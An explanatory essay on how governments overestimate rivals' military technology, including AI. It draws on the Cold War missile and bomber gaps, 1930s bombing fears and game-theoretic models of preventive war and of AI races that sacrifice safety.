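# How overestimating a rival's AI can change what states do and cause harm

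## What does it mean to overestimate a rival's technology?

In the late 1950s many American officials and defense experts believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), perhaps far enough to win a war with a surprise attack. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, possibly only a few of which could fire (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

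A government overestimates a rival's technology when it believes the technology is more capable, more numerous or closer to ready than it is. Governments act on such beliefs by buying weapons, changing their war plans and occasionally attacking. As the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the actual situation. Governments now have to judge their rivals' artificial intelligence, which is mostly software, improves from month to month and is hard to inspect from outside.

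### The model and the army

Perceived capability is what a state believes a rival's technology can do, whether or not the belief is correct. With AI, that belief can be compared with two kinds of actual capability. Model capability is what an AI model can do in tests, apart from any military use. Fielded capability is what armed forces can do with a technology in service, with their own people, data and equipment. A state can therefore judge a rival's model correctly and still misjudge what the rival's armed forces can do with it.

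DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its language models. An American analyst who judged in early 2025 that these models nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics and coding would have been right. The same analyst might then have concluded from Chinese state media that Chinese commanders had an AI adviser in battle. State media did claim that DeepSeek could give commanders a better picture of a fight. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reported those claims in 2025 alongside more modest uses, such as a Nanjing defense mobilization office's manual on planning emergency evacuations.

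Evidence that a military wants an AI tool also doesn't show that it has one that works. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of Chinese military procurement documents from a six-month period for tools built on DeepSeek's models, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. These requests show interest, but the tools may come late, work badly or never arrive. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats deployment as something analysts still have to watch for. CSET's earlier *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defense experts described their own side's difficulties in developing and deploying AI. Those articles predate DeepSeek's models, so they are better evidence about Chinese military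 institutions than about Chinese technology.

The American armed forces also struggle to put available AI to use. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks between available AI and an AI-equipped force, including cultural inertia, bureaucratic process, testing requirements and integration. A better model would remove few of these. An analyst who looks only at models could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate an army with a weaker model. A former defense official told The Cipher Brief, in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, that a three-month lead in model performance can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to operational use.

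Much of what is publicly known about AI models' abilities comes from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of the tasks a model can do, including dangerous ones. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* points out that one can price each solved problem at what a programmer would have charged for it. Nobody can price a military plan that way, because its worth depends on the mission, the risk to the force and intelligence that keeps changing.

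### Four ways to be wrong

A state can be right that a rival has a technology but overestimate how well it works. Before the Second World War, for example, governments greatly overestimated the power of strategic bombing (Jervis, *War and Misperception*, 1988).

A state can overestimate how much of a technology its rival has or will have. In 1955 American estimators forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). The Soviet Union never built a fleet of that size.

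Errors of timing are easy to confuse with errors about numbers. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb were right that a bomb was possible, but they feared that Germany would have one first. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, after German officials and physicists judged that a bomb would take three to four years. The Soviet missile force is a mixed case. When American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of its size in 1961, they still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and a large buildup did follow later in the decade. The expectation of hundreds of missiles was badly wrong for 1961 but much closer to the truth by 1969.

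Finally, an estimate can be wrong about intentions. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), distinguishes misjudged capabilities from misjudged intentions because they lead to war in different ways. In practice, the first error can cause the second. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states assess their adversaries, describes a school of thought in which states should use a rival's military capabilities to assess its intentions. A state that does this with an inflated count of the rival's weapons will also overestimate the rival's hostility. Even with a correct count, analysts can disagree about intentions. During the Soviet buildup of the 1960s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts generally leaned toward the view that Moscow wanted supremacy in every kind of strategic weapon, while the Board of National Estimates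 doubted that Moscow could realistically hope for decisive superiority.

### Where the errors come from

Some overestimates are honest mistakes. Robert McNamara, who became US secretary of defense in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread limited data on Soviet missiles and had not meant to mislead anyone. A common cause of such mistakes is mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will do what one's own side would do. American estimators expected a big Soviet bomber fleet partly because the United States had built one, though the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing. Mirror-imaging can also lead to underestimates. Balzer (2024) describes how James Schlesinger, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, blamed both kinds of error on the flawed assumption that the adversary was "rational" and thought like an American.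 In his view, this assumption led to the illusory fears of the 1950s and later to the expectation that Moscow would forgo an expensive buildup.

A worst-case estimate is a judgment of the most dangerous capability a rival could plausibly have, and the people who make it know it is probably too high. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara defended the practice for nuclear planning: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." He applied this to both the capabilities and the intentions of a potential attacker. The method is sensible for deciding how many missiles must survive an attack. It leads to error when people repeat the estimate without saying it is a worst case, and a legislator or a newspaper mistakes it for the force the rival is expected to have.

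A rival may also bluff. The US agencies noted in 1961 that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength." In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a 2020 roundtable introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings argued that AI makes bluffing easier. Foreign observers could see a Cold War navy's ships in port, but they cannot easily tell whether an AI demonstration is real or relies on people working out of sight.

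Promoters exaggerate to get money from investors, customers or a budget committee, and a foreign government hears the claims too. Cummings gives the commercial examples of people who posed as appointment-scheduling chatbots and a driverless-car industry that had spent more than $100 billion by 2020 without showing that a car could drive for long without a safety driver. Motives are hard to separate in any single case. The Air Force stood to gain from a high count of Soviet missiles because it would operate many of the American missiles bought in response, but by McNamara's account it also believed the count.

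### Why a wrong belief can be dangerous

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. In 1967 McNamara listed the American force as 1,000 missiles in protected underground launchers, 656 more on submarines, most of them at sea at any time, and about 600 bombers, some 40 percent of them on high alert. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. McNamara leaned toward this approach in his 1962 "No Cities" speech, which named the enemy's military forces, not its civilians, as the proper target. A government that overestimates a rival's counterforce capability will doubt that its own second-strike force can survive.

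Samuel Huntington, in a classic essay that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted, defined an arms race as a relationship in which two states' military preparations are "intimately and directly interrelated." The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected that applying the term to the Soviet-American rivalry misleads as much as it informs. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, partly agreed but thought the popular usage not unreasonable, since each country treated the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programs almost desperately. States in such a relationship respond to what they believe about each other's programs, so an overestimate can affect their own military preparations.

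In a security dilemma, steps a state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Jervis's 1978 article gives an example from a 1903 memorandum, in which the British army considered building a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The army therefore favored building, but it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

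A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. It differs from a preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks the other side is about to attack. Jervis finds pressure toward both kinds of attack in 1914. German leaders thought that whoever struck first would gain greatly, and that their own position would weaken over time. He suspects that the fear of decline might have led to war even without the advantage of striking first. Overestimating a rival's future technology adds to that fear.

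### When arming is the mistake

A false belief does not always produce a bad policy. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) offers a way to judge the policy separately, by asking whether a buildup is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. Arming is the right choice when the state's security environment calls for it, even if it may provoke a war. A buildup that poorly fits that environment is suboptimal. It and any race that follows lower the state's own security and make war unnecessarily likely.

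Many officials have reasoned otherwise. Richard Perle, who later became an assistant secretary of defense, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms. It would need them if the Soviets were aggressive, and would have wasted only money if they were not. This argument fails if a peaceful rival becomes afraid and builds up its own arms in response, because the first state's spending will have made the rival more dangerous.

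Overestimating a rival and arming suboptimally can happen together, but either can happen without the other. A government can judge its rival correctly and still buy the wrong weapons to please an industry at home, or it can arm sensibly based on a belief that turns out to be false. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint, but grants that American scientists were right to urge it given what they knew in 1942. Jervis explains this apparent contradiction in his 1988 article. People can judge a belief by how things turned out or by how reasonable it was given the evidence at the time, and the two standards often give different answers.

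### A test for the cases

To treat a past alarm as a case in which an overestimate changed what a state did, one needs evidence of four things:

1. People with influence over policy held the belief.
2. The belief was false at the time they held it.
3. The state changed its behavior.
4. Without the error, the state would probably have acted differently.

It is hard to know what leaders believe, because they say what they want others to think they believe, and some, Jervis notes, work out their views afterward to fit what they have already done. It can also be hard to know what was true at the time. In Jervis's view only war can determine the true military balance, and an official who thought something 90 percent likely was not necessarily wrong just because it didn't happen once. The date of the evidence matters especially with AI. Cummings's essay shows image-recognition software mistaking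 road vehicles in odd poses for a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. That was fair evidence against grand claims in 2020, but it is a poor guide to AI in 2026. Anyone who calls a claim exaggerated has to give the claim, its date and the evidence available then.

The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet, because no archive records what would have happened otherwise. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which follows the corrected 1961 estimate in the official collection, still showed Minuteman, a new American ICBM, increasing from none to 900 by 1967. If fear of Soviet missiles had driven American missile building, one might expect the plans to have shrunk once the fear proved groundless. The memorandum is consistent with three explanations: the fear may never have been the main cause, the program may by then have gained its own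 supporters, or the planners may have been looking ahead to the Soviet growth that the agencies still predicted.

Levy adds that a deeper conflict may produce both a false belief and an attack, in which case the belief did not cause the attack. Even within one war, some errors can matter much more than others. Jervis thinks that Germany would probably have fought in 1914 even if it had known that Britain, France and Russia would all oppose it, but that Europe's leaders might well have held back had they known the war would last four years. Finding people who saw similar evidence but did not share a false belief can reduce the guesswork about its effects. For example, the US Army and Navy doubted the missile gap at the time, so the forces they wanted are some guide to what a less frightened government would have bought.

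Famous false alarms are also a biased sample, because they became famous when a government acted on a threat that proved exaggerated. Overestimates that changed nothing give historians little to write about, and Jervis observes that scholars study conflict more than peaceful dealings. A list of false alarms also leaves out underestimates and alarms that proved correct. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office warned that Germany would arm as fast as it could. Military officials generally disagreed. Vansittart was right, though Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or reasoning than they did. A new warning about a rival's AI could prove false, like the missile gap, or correct, like Vansittart's warning, and the number of well-known false alarms does not help in deciding which.

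## How does an overestimate change what a state does?

The same overestimate can lead to very different responses. In the 1930s, British politicians who wanted to appease Hitler and those who wanted to resist him both overestimated the German air force. As Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception*, the appeasers treated German bombers as a reason to avoid war, while their opponents treated them as a reason to build more British aircraft. A state that believes its rival is ahead may build more weapons, disperse its forces or put them on higher alert, copy the rival's technology, concede in a crisis, or attack first. Its choice depends on what else it believes, especially about what the rival wants and whether its own position will improve or worsen with time.

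### Building more weapons

A state builds more weapons only if it believes that its rival's forces threaten it and that more weapons would reduce the threat. Its taxpayers bear the immediate cost. In a security dilemma, the rival also builds more weapons, and people in both countries are harmed.

Jervis's spiral model describes this danger. In it, two states that could settle their differences exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to prevent war, and the threats confirm the other's fears. He contrasts this with a model, based on the Second World War, in which deterrence fails because an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to fight. The two models imply opposite policies, since concessions that would calm a frightened rival could encourage an aggressive one. Jervis thinks people who argue about which model to apply mostly disagree about a particular state's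 intentions.

Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are more dramatic than cooperative ones. For example, the Soviet Union's withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression. Overcounting a rival's weapons strengthens this bias. But growing hostility doesn't prove that either side has misjudged the other. The United States and Japan became more hostile to each other in the 1930s because their goals were incompatible. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow that dominance.

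### Dispersing forces and raising alert levels

A state disperses its forces or puts them on higher alert when it believes a surprise attack could destroy them, or cut them off from their commanders, before it could use them. Dispersal can be fairly harmless. Spreading bombers over more airfields makes them harder to destroy without giving them any new ability to attack.

Higher alert is riskier because it leaves less time to check whether a warning is real. Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may also let local commanders decide when to fire nuclear weapons, and Jervis notes that this could make it hard to keep control in a crisis. A rival that sees the preparations may think an attack is coming and raise its own alert level. If a mistaken launch follows, it will harm people in both countries and probably in others that had no part in the dispute.

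### Copying a technology that may not work

A state may copy a rival's technology even if it thinks the technology is unlikely to work, because it fears being the only side without it. The rival's spending can look like evidence that the idea is sound, even if the rival is spending because of a similar fear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that a demonstration that a technology is possible can increase competition. An exaggerated demonstration could have the same effect if foreign observers believe it.

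If the technology fails, the copying state's taxpayers lose their money, and its soldiers may die if commanders rely on the technology. Sometimes the copy works even though the rival's program never did. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would not succeed in developing an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." The United States built working bombs and used them against Japan, not Germany.

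### Conceding in a crisis

A state concedes when it believes that fighting would be worse for it than giving way. The concession may also harm others, as when Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938.

Jervis uses the term "self-deterrence" for cases in which a state holds back because of a danger it has largely imagined. British estimates of the damage each ton of German bombs would do were too high by a factor of 25. Nearly all the estimates were extrapolations from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study. The British also misread the German air force, which existed mainly to support ground troops and had no doctrine, plans or aircraft for strategic bombing.

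Whether these estimates caused appeasement is less clear. Jervis argues that they were as much a product of British policies as a cause of them. The Royal Air Force supplied much of the intelligence, and its independence from the army and navy rested on the belief that bombing could decide wars. The appeasers needed a reason to conciliate Germany and wanted to avoid a large army that might tie Britain to allies. A threat from the air helped them justify both. Better intelligence might therefore have changed British policy less than the size of the error suggests.

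A rival may encourage such errors on purpose. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war costs each side $20. If each state is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war and will accept no less, so no division satisfies both.

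Overestimating a rival has the opposite effect in this example. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning. Each then expects $30 from war, so both would accept any division that gives each at least that much. If one state wrongly thinks it has only a 30 percent chance, it will settle for as little as $10. War becomes less likely, but the mistaken state may get up to $20 less from the settlement than if it knew the truth.

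Leaders know things about their own forces that their rivals don't. Fearon shows that asking them would not help, because a state that could get a better deal by claiming to be strong would make the claim whether or not it was true. A rival can learn more from a costly signal, an act that is believed because a bluffer would be less willing to take it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops and signing alliances. Some of these acts are convincing partly because they create a real risk of war.

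States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by showing Russia its army's strength. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Russia therefore underestimated Japan and refused to compromise.

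### Attacking first

A state that launches a preventive attack must believe that its rival will otherwise gain a dangerous advantage and that an attack would probably prevent this. It must also doubt that the two could reach a lasting agreement. Fearon thinks this doubt needs explaining, because a rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak and should be willing to offer concessions. His explanation is that the rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong. He calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even between states that judge each other's strength correctly. Overestimating how strong the rival will become makes the problem look worse than it is.

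A similar problem arises when striking first greatly improves a state's chances of winning. Suppose, in Fearon's $100 example again, that one state would win 80 percent of the time if it struck first but only 30 percent if its rival did. It could expect $60 from attacking first, and its rival could expect $50 from doing the same. No division of $100 can give them both that much, so each will be tempted to attack. A state that overestimates its rival's ability to strike first may wrongly conclude that the two are in this position.

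Secrecy makes preventive attacks more likely. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. If rivals could see every such investment, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would last. But a state that can hide its investment may be tempted to finish a new weapon before anyone can react. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A government that finds no sign of a weapons program can't be sure that none exists, so it may attack a country that isn't building a weapon.

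A simple calculation shows how much a state's choice can depend on its estimate. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would do the state 100 units of harm, while a preventive attack would do it 20 units of harm and prevent the breakthrough 80 percent of the time. If the breakthrough has a 30 percent chance of happening, the expected harm from waiting is 30 units. The expected harm from attacking is 26 units, made up of 20 from the attack itself and 6 (one fifth of 30) from the chance that the attack fails and the breakthrough happens anyway.

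| Chance of a breakthrough | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 30 | 26 |

Attacking is worthwhile when the chance is above 25 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent but the state believes it is 30 percent, it will attack and expect to be 4 units better off. The attack will instead leave it 12 units worse off on average. Even a careful government that calculates correctly can launch a needless attack if it overestimates the chance.

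Misjudging the breakthrough's effects can be just as harmful. If the loss from it would really be 40 instead of 100, an attack would be worthwhile only when the chance of a breakthrough was above 62.5 percent. A state that correctly put the chance at 30 percent but wrongly believed the loss would be 100 would still attack.

The example counts only the attacker's costs, not the deaths the attack would cause in the rival country. It also leaves out retaliation, the spread of the war to other states, and the possibility that the attack would make the rival more determined to get the technology. If retaliation raised the attacker's cost from 20 to 40, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The 80 percent success rate may also be wrong. Jervis suggests that leaders who are pessimistic about the future may exaggerate their chances of winning now, because they want to believe that their problem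 has a solution. The same fear could then lead them to overestimate both the danger and the attack's chance of success.

The example also assumes that a state must attack immediately or not at all, although it could negotiate or gather more intelligence first. *Peaceful Uncertainty* describes a model in which states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities instead of knowing them in advance. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but models that ignore the uncertainty predict too many wars. A state that isn't sure its rival will overtake it has a reason to wait and update its estimate, unless it thinks waiting would mean losing its last chance to act.

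### Cutting corners on safety

Overestimates can also do harm without a war, by leading states to rush a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of two states competing to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state starts with a research capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, so a state that invests more in safety is less likely to win.

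The winner then uses the technology. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of using it successfully and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives both states 0. If the winner succeeds, the loser gets a payoff between 0 and 1 that falls as the enmity between the two states rises. At the highest level of enmity, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, so a state has little reason to be careful.

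Decisiveness is how much a lead in performance affects who wins the race. When it is low, luck plays a large part and the weaker state often wins, but when it is very high, even a slight lead almost always wins. High decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because a state can then win by cutting safety slightly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. Both choose the same level of safety, and they are fairly careful because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. In the second, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, and this is never safer than the first. A strong state expects to win, so it can be careful. A weak state cuts corners to improve its chances, and most of the danger comes from weak states that win.

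In the third condition, both states' capabilities are public, and the size of the gap between them matters most. A state that is far ahead can invest in safety and still win, and its rival gains little by neglecting safety. If the two are close, either might win by being slightly less careful, so both cut safety sharply. Revealing capabilities therefore lowers the risk if one state is far ahead, but raises it if they are close.

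Decisiveness determines which effect is larger on average. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public information is more dangerous than private information. As decisiveness falls, a small lead no longer ensures victory in a close race, so both states quickly become more careful and public information becomes safer than private information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 out of 1, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6.

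In an earlier model from 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, less hopefully, that when enmity is high, a race is riskier if the competitors know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. But they assumed that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same behavior when they make decisiveness infinite, so in their model, whether openness makes a race riskier depends partly on how much luck is involved.

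Under that assumption, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.09 leaves a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of disaster. Suppose the lead is really 0.9, but the leader overestimates its rival and thinks the lead is only 0.09. If it follows the same rule, it will accept a 90 percent chance of disaster in a race it could have won safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model this mistake, since the states in their model may lack information but still know the correct odds.

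An overestimate by the state that is behind is harder to assess. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can wait until they learn how to make a technology safer. If enmity is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly close to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Overestimating the leader's capability could therefore make one state give up and another gamble. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the model assumes that each state knows the other's capability, so it too leaves out false beliefs.

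The historical evidence for these models is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily to build one and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But scientists can publish less without being less careful, and those on the project had investigated Teller's fear and found it improbable.

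They also contrast the Soviet satellite Sputnik, whose public launch in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own program, with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race. Both cases are consistent with the model, but there are other possible explanations. The Soviet Union was already the main American rival before Sputnik, and South Africa was too small to draw either superpower into a race.

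### When an overestimate can keep the peace

An overestimate can prevent a war if the state that makes it would otherwise have attacked. Russia underestimated Japan in 1904. If Russian leaders had thought Japan was as strong as it was, or stronger, they might have offered a compromise, and most historians think Japan would have accepted one. A weak country may likewise be safer if it lets a stronger neighbor overestimate its defenses.

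The effect of an overestimate depends heavily on which state makes it. In the 1930s, fear of bombing helped Hitler by restraining Britain, which wanted to preserve the existing order. The same fear in Berlin might have helped keep the peace. The effect also depends on whether a state overestimates its rival's current or future strength. Exaggerating current strength gives it a reason not to attack, while exaggerating future strength gives it a reason to attack soon.

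Even a correct belief that the other side is stronger won't deter a state that finds peace intolerable. In 1941 Japanese leaders overestimated their chances against the United States, but Jervis argues that they didn't need to expect victory to attack. Avoiding war would have meant giving up control of China, which they saw as sacrificing their national survival, so an overestimate of American strength might not have stopped them. Overestimating a rival's strength works best as a deterrent when a state would like to gain something by force but can accept not having it.

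## What did the missile gap change?

The missile gap grew out of an earlier false alarm about bombers. At a Moscow air show on July 13, 1955, American air attachés counted 28 of the long-range bombers that the United States called Bisons. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice that number. They predicted future production from the floor space of the Moscow factory, assuming that it would run two shifts and that workers would get faster with practice. They also included a second factory, which the Soviet Union never built. In 1956 the US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, it never fielded more than 150, plus 50 refueling tankers.

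A group of CIA economists found the error by reading the bombers' tail numbers. The last two digits ran only from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, so the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. He adds that the Air Force also expected 500 bombers because its own studies showed that the Soviet Union would need about that many to destroy the American targets it supposedly wanted to hit. When Soviet missile tests began, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept the assumption behind it. Kaplan writes that the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and left the number at 500.

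### From 500 missiles to four

Until the summer of 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted in their National Intelligence Estimates, which set out their agreed judgments, that the first Soviet ICBMs would be operational in 1960 or 1961. This was close to the truth. In August the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies then changed their prediction to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

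In December 1957, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* made the greatest overestimate of the Soviet missile force. It defined a first operational capability as 10 missiles with trained crews at finished launch sites. It judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after that point, and 500 two or at most three years after it. Later writers give different years for the 500 because both the starting date and the interval could vary, which put the estimated date anywhere from mid-1960 to mid-1962.

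In August 1958 the agencies delayed this schedule slightly, estimating in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By February 1960 they had seen fewer tests than they expected and no longer believed the Soviet Union was running a crash program. They now expected it to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960).

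Six months later, US intelligence agencies could not agree on how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programs instead of a single forecast. The director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, chose the program that led to 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force chose the one that led to 700, and the Army and Navy chose the one that led to 200.

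The table compares the main projections with the number of launchers that CIA analysts later established.

| Date of estimate | Projected for mid-1961 | Projected for mid-1963 | Air Force projection for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | None | None |
| August 1958 | Up to 500 | None | None |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA's choice) | 150 | 400 | 700 |
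| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (at that date) | 75–125 | 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

Many of the figures that people still quote for 1961 are estimates of different things. The figure of 500 was a judgment of what Soviet industry could achieve. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts for mid-1961 that the agencies had made the year before: 150 from the CIA, 200 from the Air Force and 50 from the Army and Navy. Kaplan dates the figure of 50 to February 1960, but at that time the Army and Navy still expected about 140. By June 1961 they expected only "a few." The majority preferred 50 to 100, which an official note in the State Department's collection soon called "probably too high."

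Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the Pentagon in 1961, later publicized the figure of four. Garthoff gives the same number, as does the CIA's later count. That figure is compatible with the September estimate of 10 to 25 because the agencies were allowing for launchers they had not found. They had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, according to the Office of the Historian's text of the estimate. If the low end of the estimate was right, the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo from its test range and perhaps one other site.

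The agencies had exaggerated only some kinds of Soviet missile. In September 1961 they still believed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The new evidence strongly supported that figure.

### Why so many people believed it

Howard Stoertz, a former Soviet specialist on the staff that drafted the estimates, reviewed the affair for the CIA in 1968. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he concluded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis, "but they did not cause it." He blamed the impression that Soviet missiles and satellites had made on officials, legislators and the public. He also blamed public comparisons between the missiles the Soviet Union might build and those the United States planned to build. Stoertz was judging his own office, so he had a reason to be lenient. But the order of events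 partly supports him, since Sputnik had caused alarm two months before the agencies produced the December estimate, and the estimates then added numbers to that alarm.

Soviet leaders encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles." That June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper for their superiors. They had some reason to believe it, because US intelligence agencies had noted in 1957 that such Soviet announcements usually had real performance behind them. The Soviet Union had also tested an ICBM before the United States did, and Khrushchev's bluff worked because he exaggerated that achievement.

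The agencies could not check the claim because they had few photographs. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed the main missile test centers but little of the territory where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs. President Eisenhower, worried about Soviet protests, stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, a suspected ICBM site. That ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

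With so little coverage, analysts decided that a lack of evidence for deployment did not mean there had been none. This was reasonable at first, but became less so as other expected signs failed to appear. By 1960 Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, had calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and he could find no trace of such an effort. Army intelligence officers argued that year that the missing signs were themselves evidence, and that dismissing them led to "unrealistic over-estimation."

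People who believed in the missile gap could interpret evidence against it as a failure of intelligence. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that built the American Atlas missile, pointed out that his firm needed at least 20 tests before it could declare a missile ready. He was right that six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960, but he concluded that the CIA had missed some tests rather than that the forecast was too high. An investigation found nothing to support him. His Air Force sources may have included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count.

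Analysts also raised the estimates by assuming the worst. Garthoff recalls that they leaned toward the most dangerous plausible threat because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only cost money. The figure of 500 missiles began in 1957 as the agencies' definition of a "substantial operational capability", which they admitted was arbitrary. In 1958 they added a footnote saying that their numbers did not represent probable Soviet stockpiles, but it had little influence on the public debate. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

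In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no gap, because intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senators suspected a trick, and at a hearing a week later CIA director Allen Dulles faced hours of hostile questions. Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed. Dulles explained that better evidence had allowed the CIA to judge actual Soviet decisions. The figures he was defending for 1961 were still at least 35 times too high.

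### Interests, elections and the British comparison

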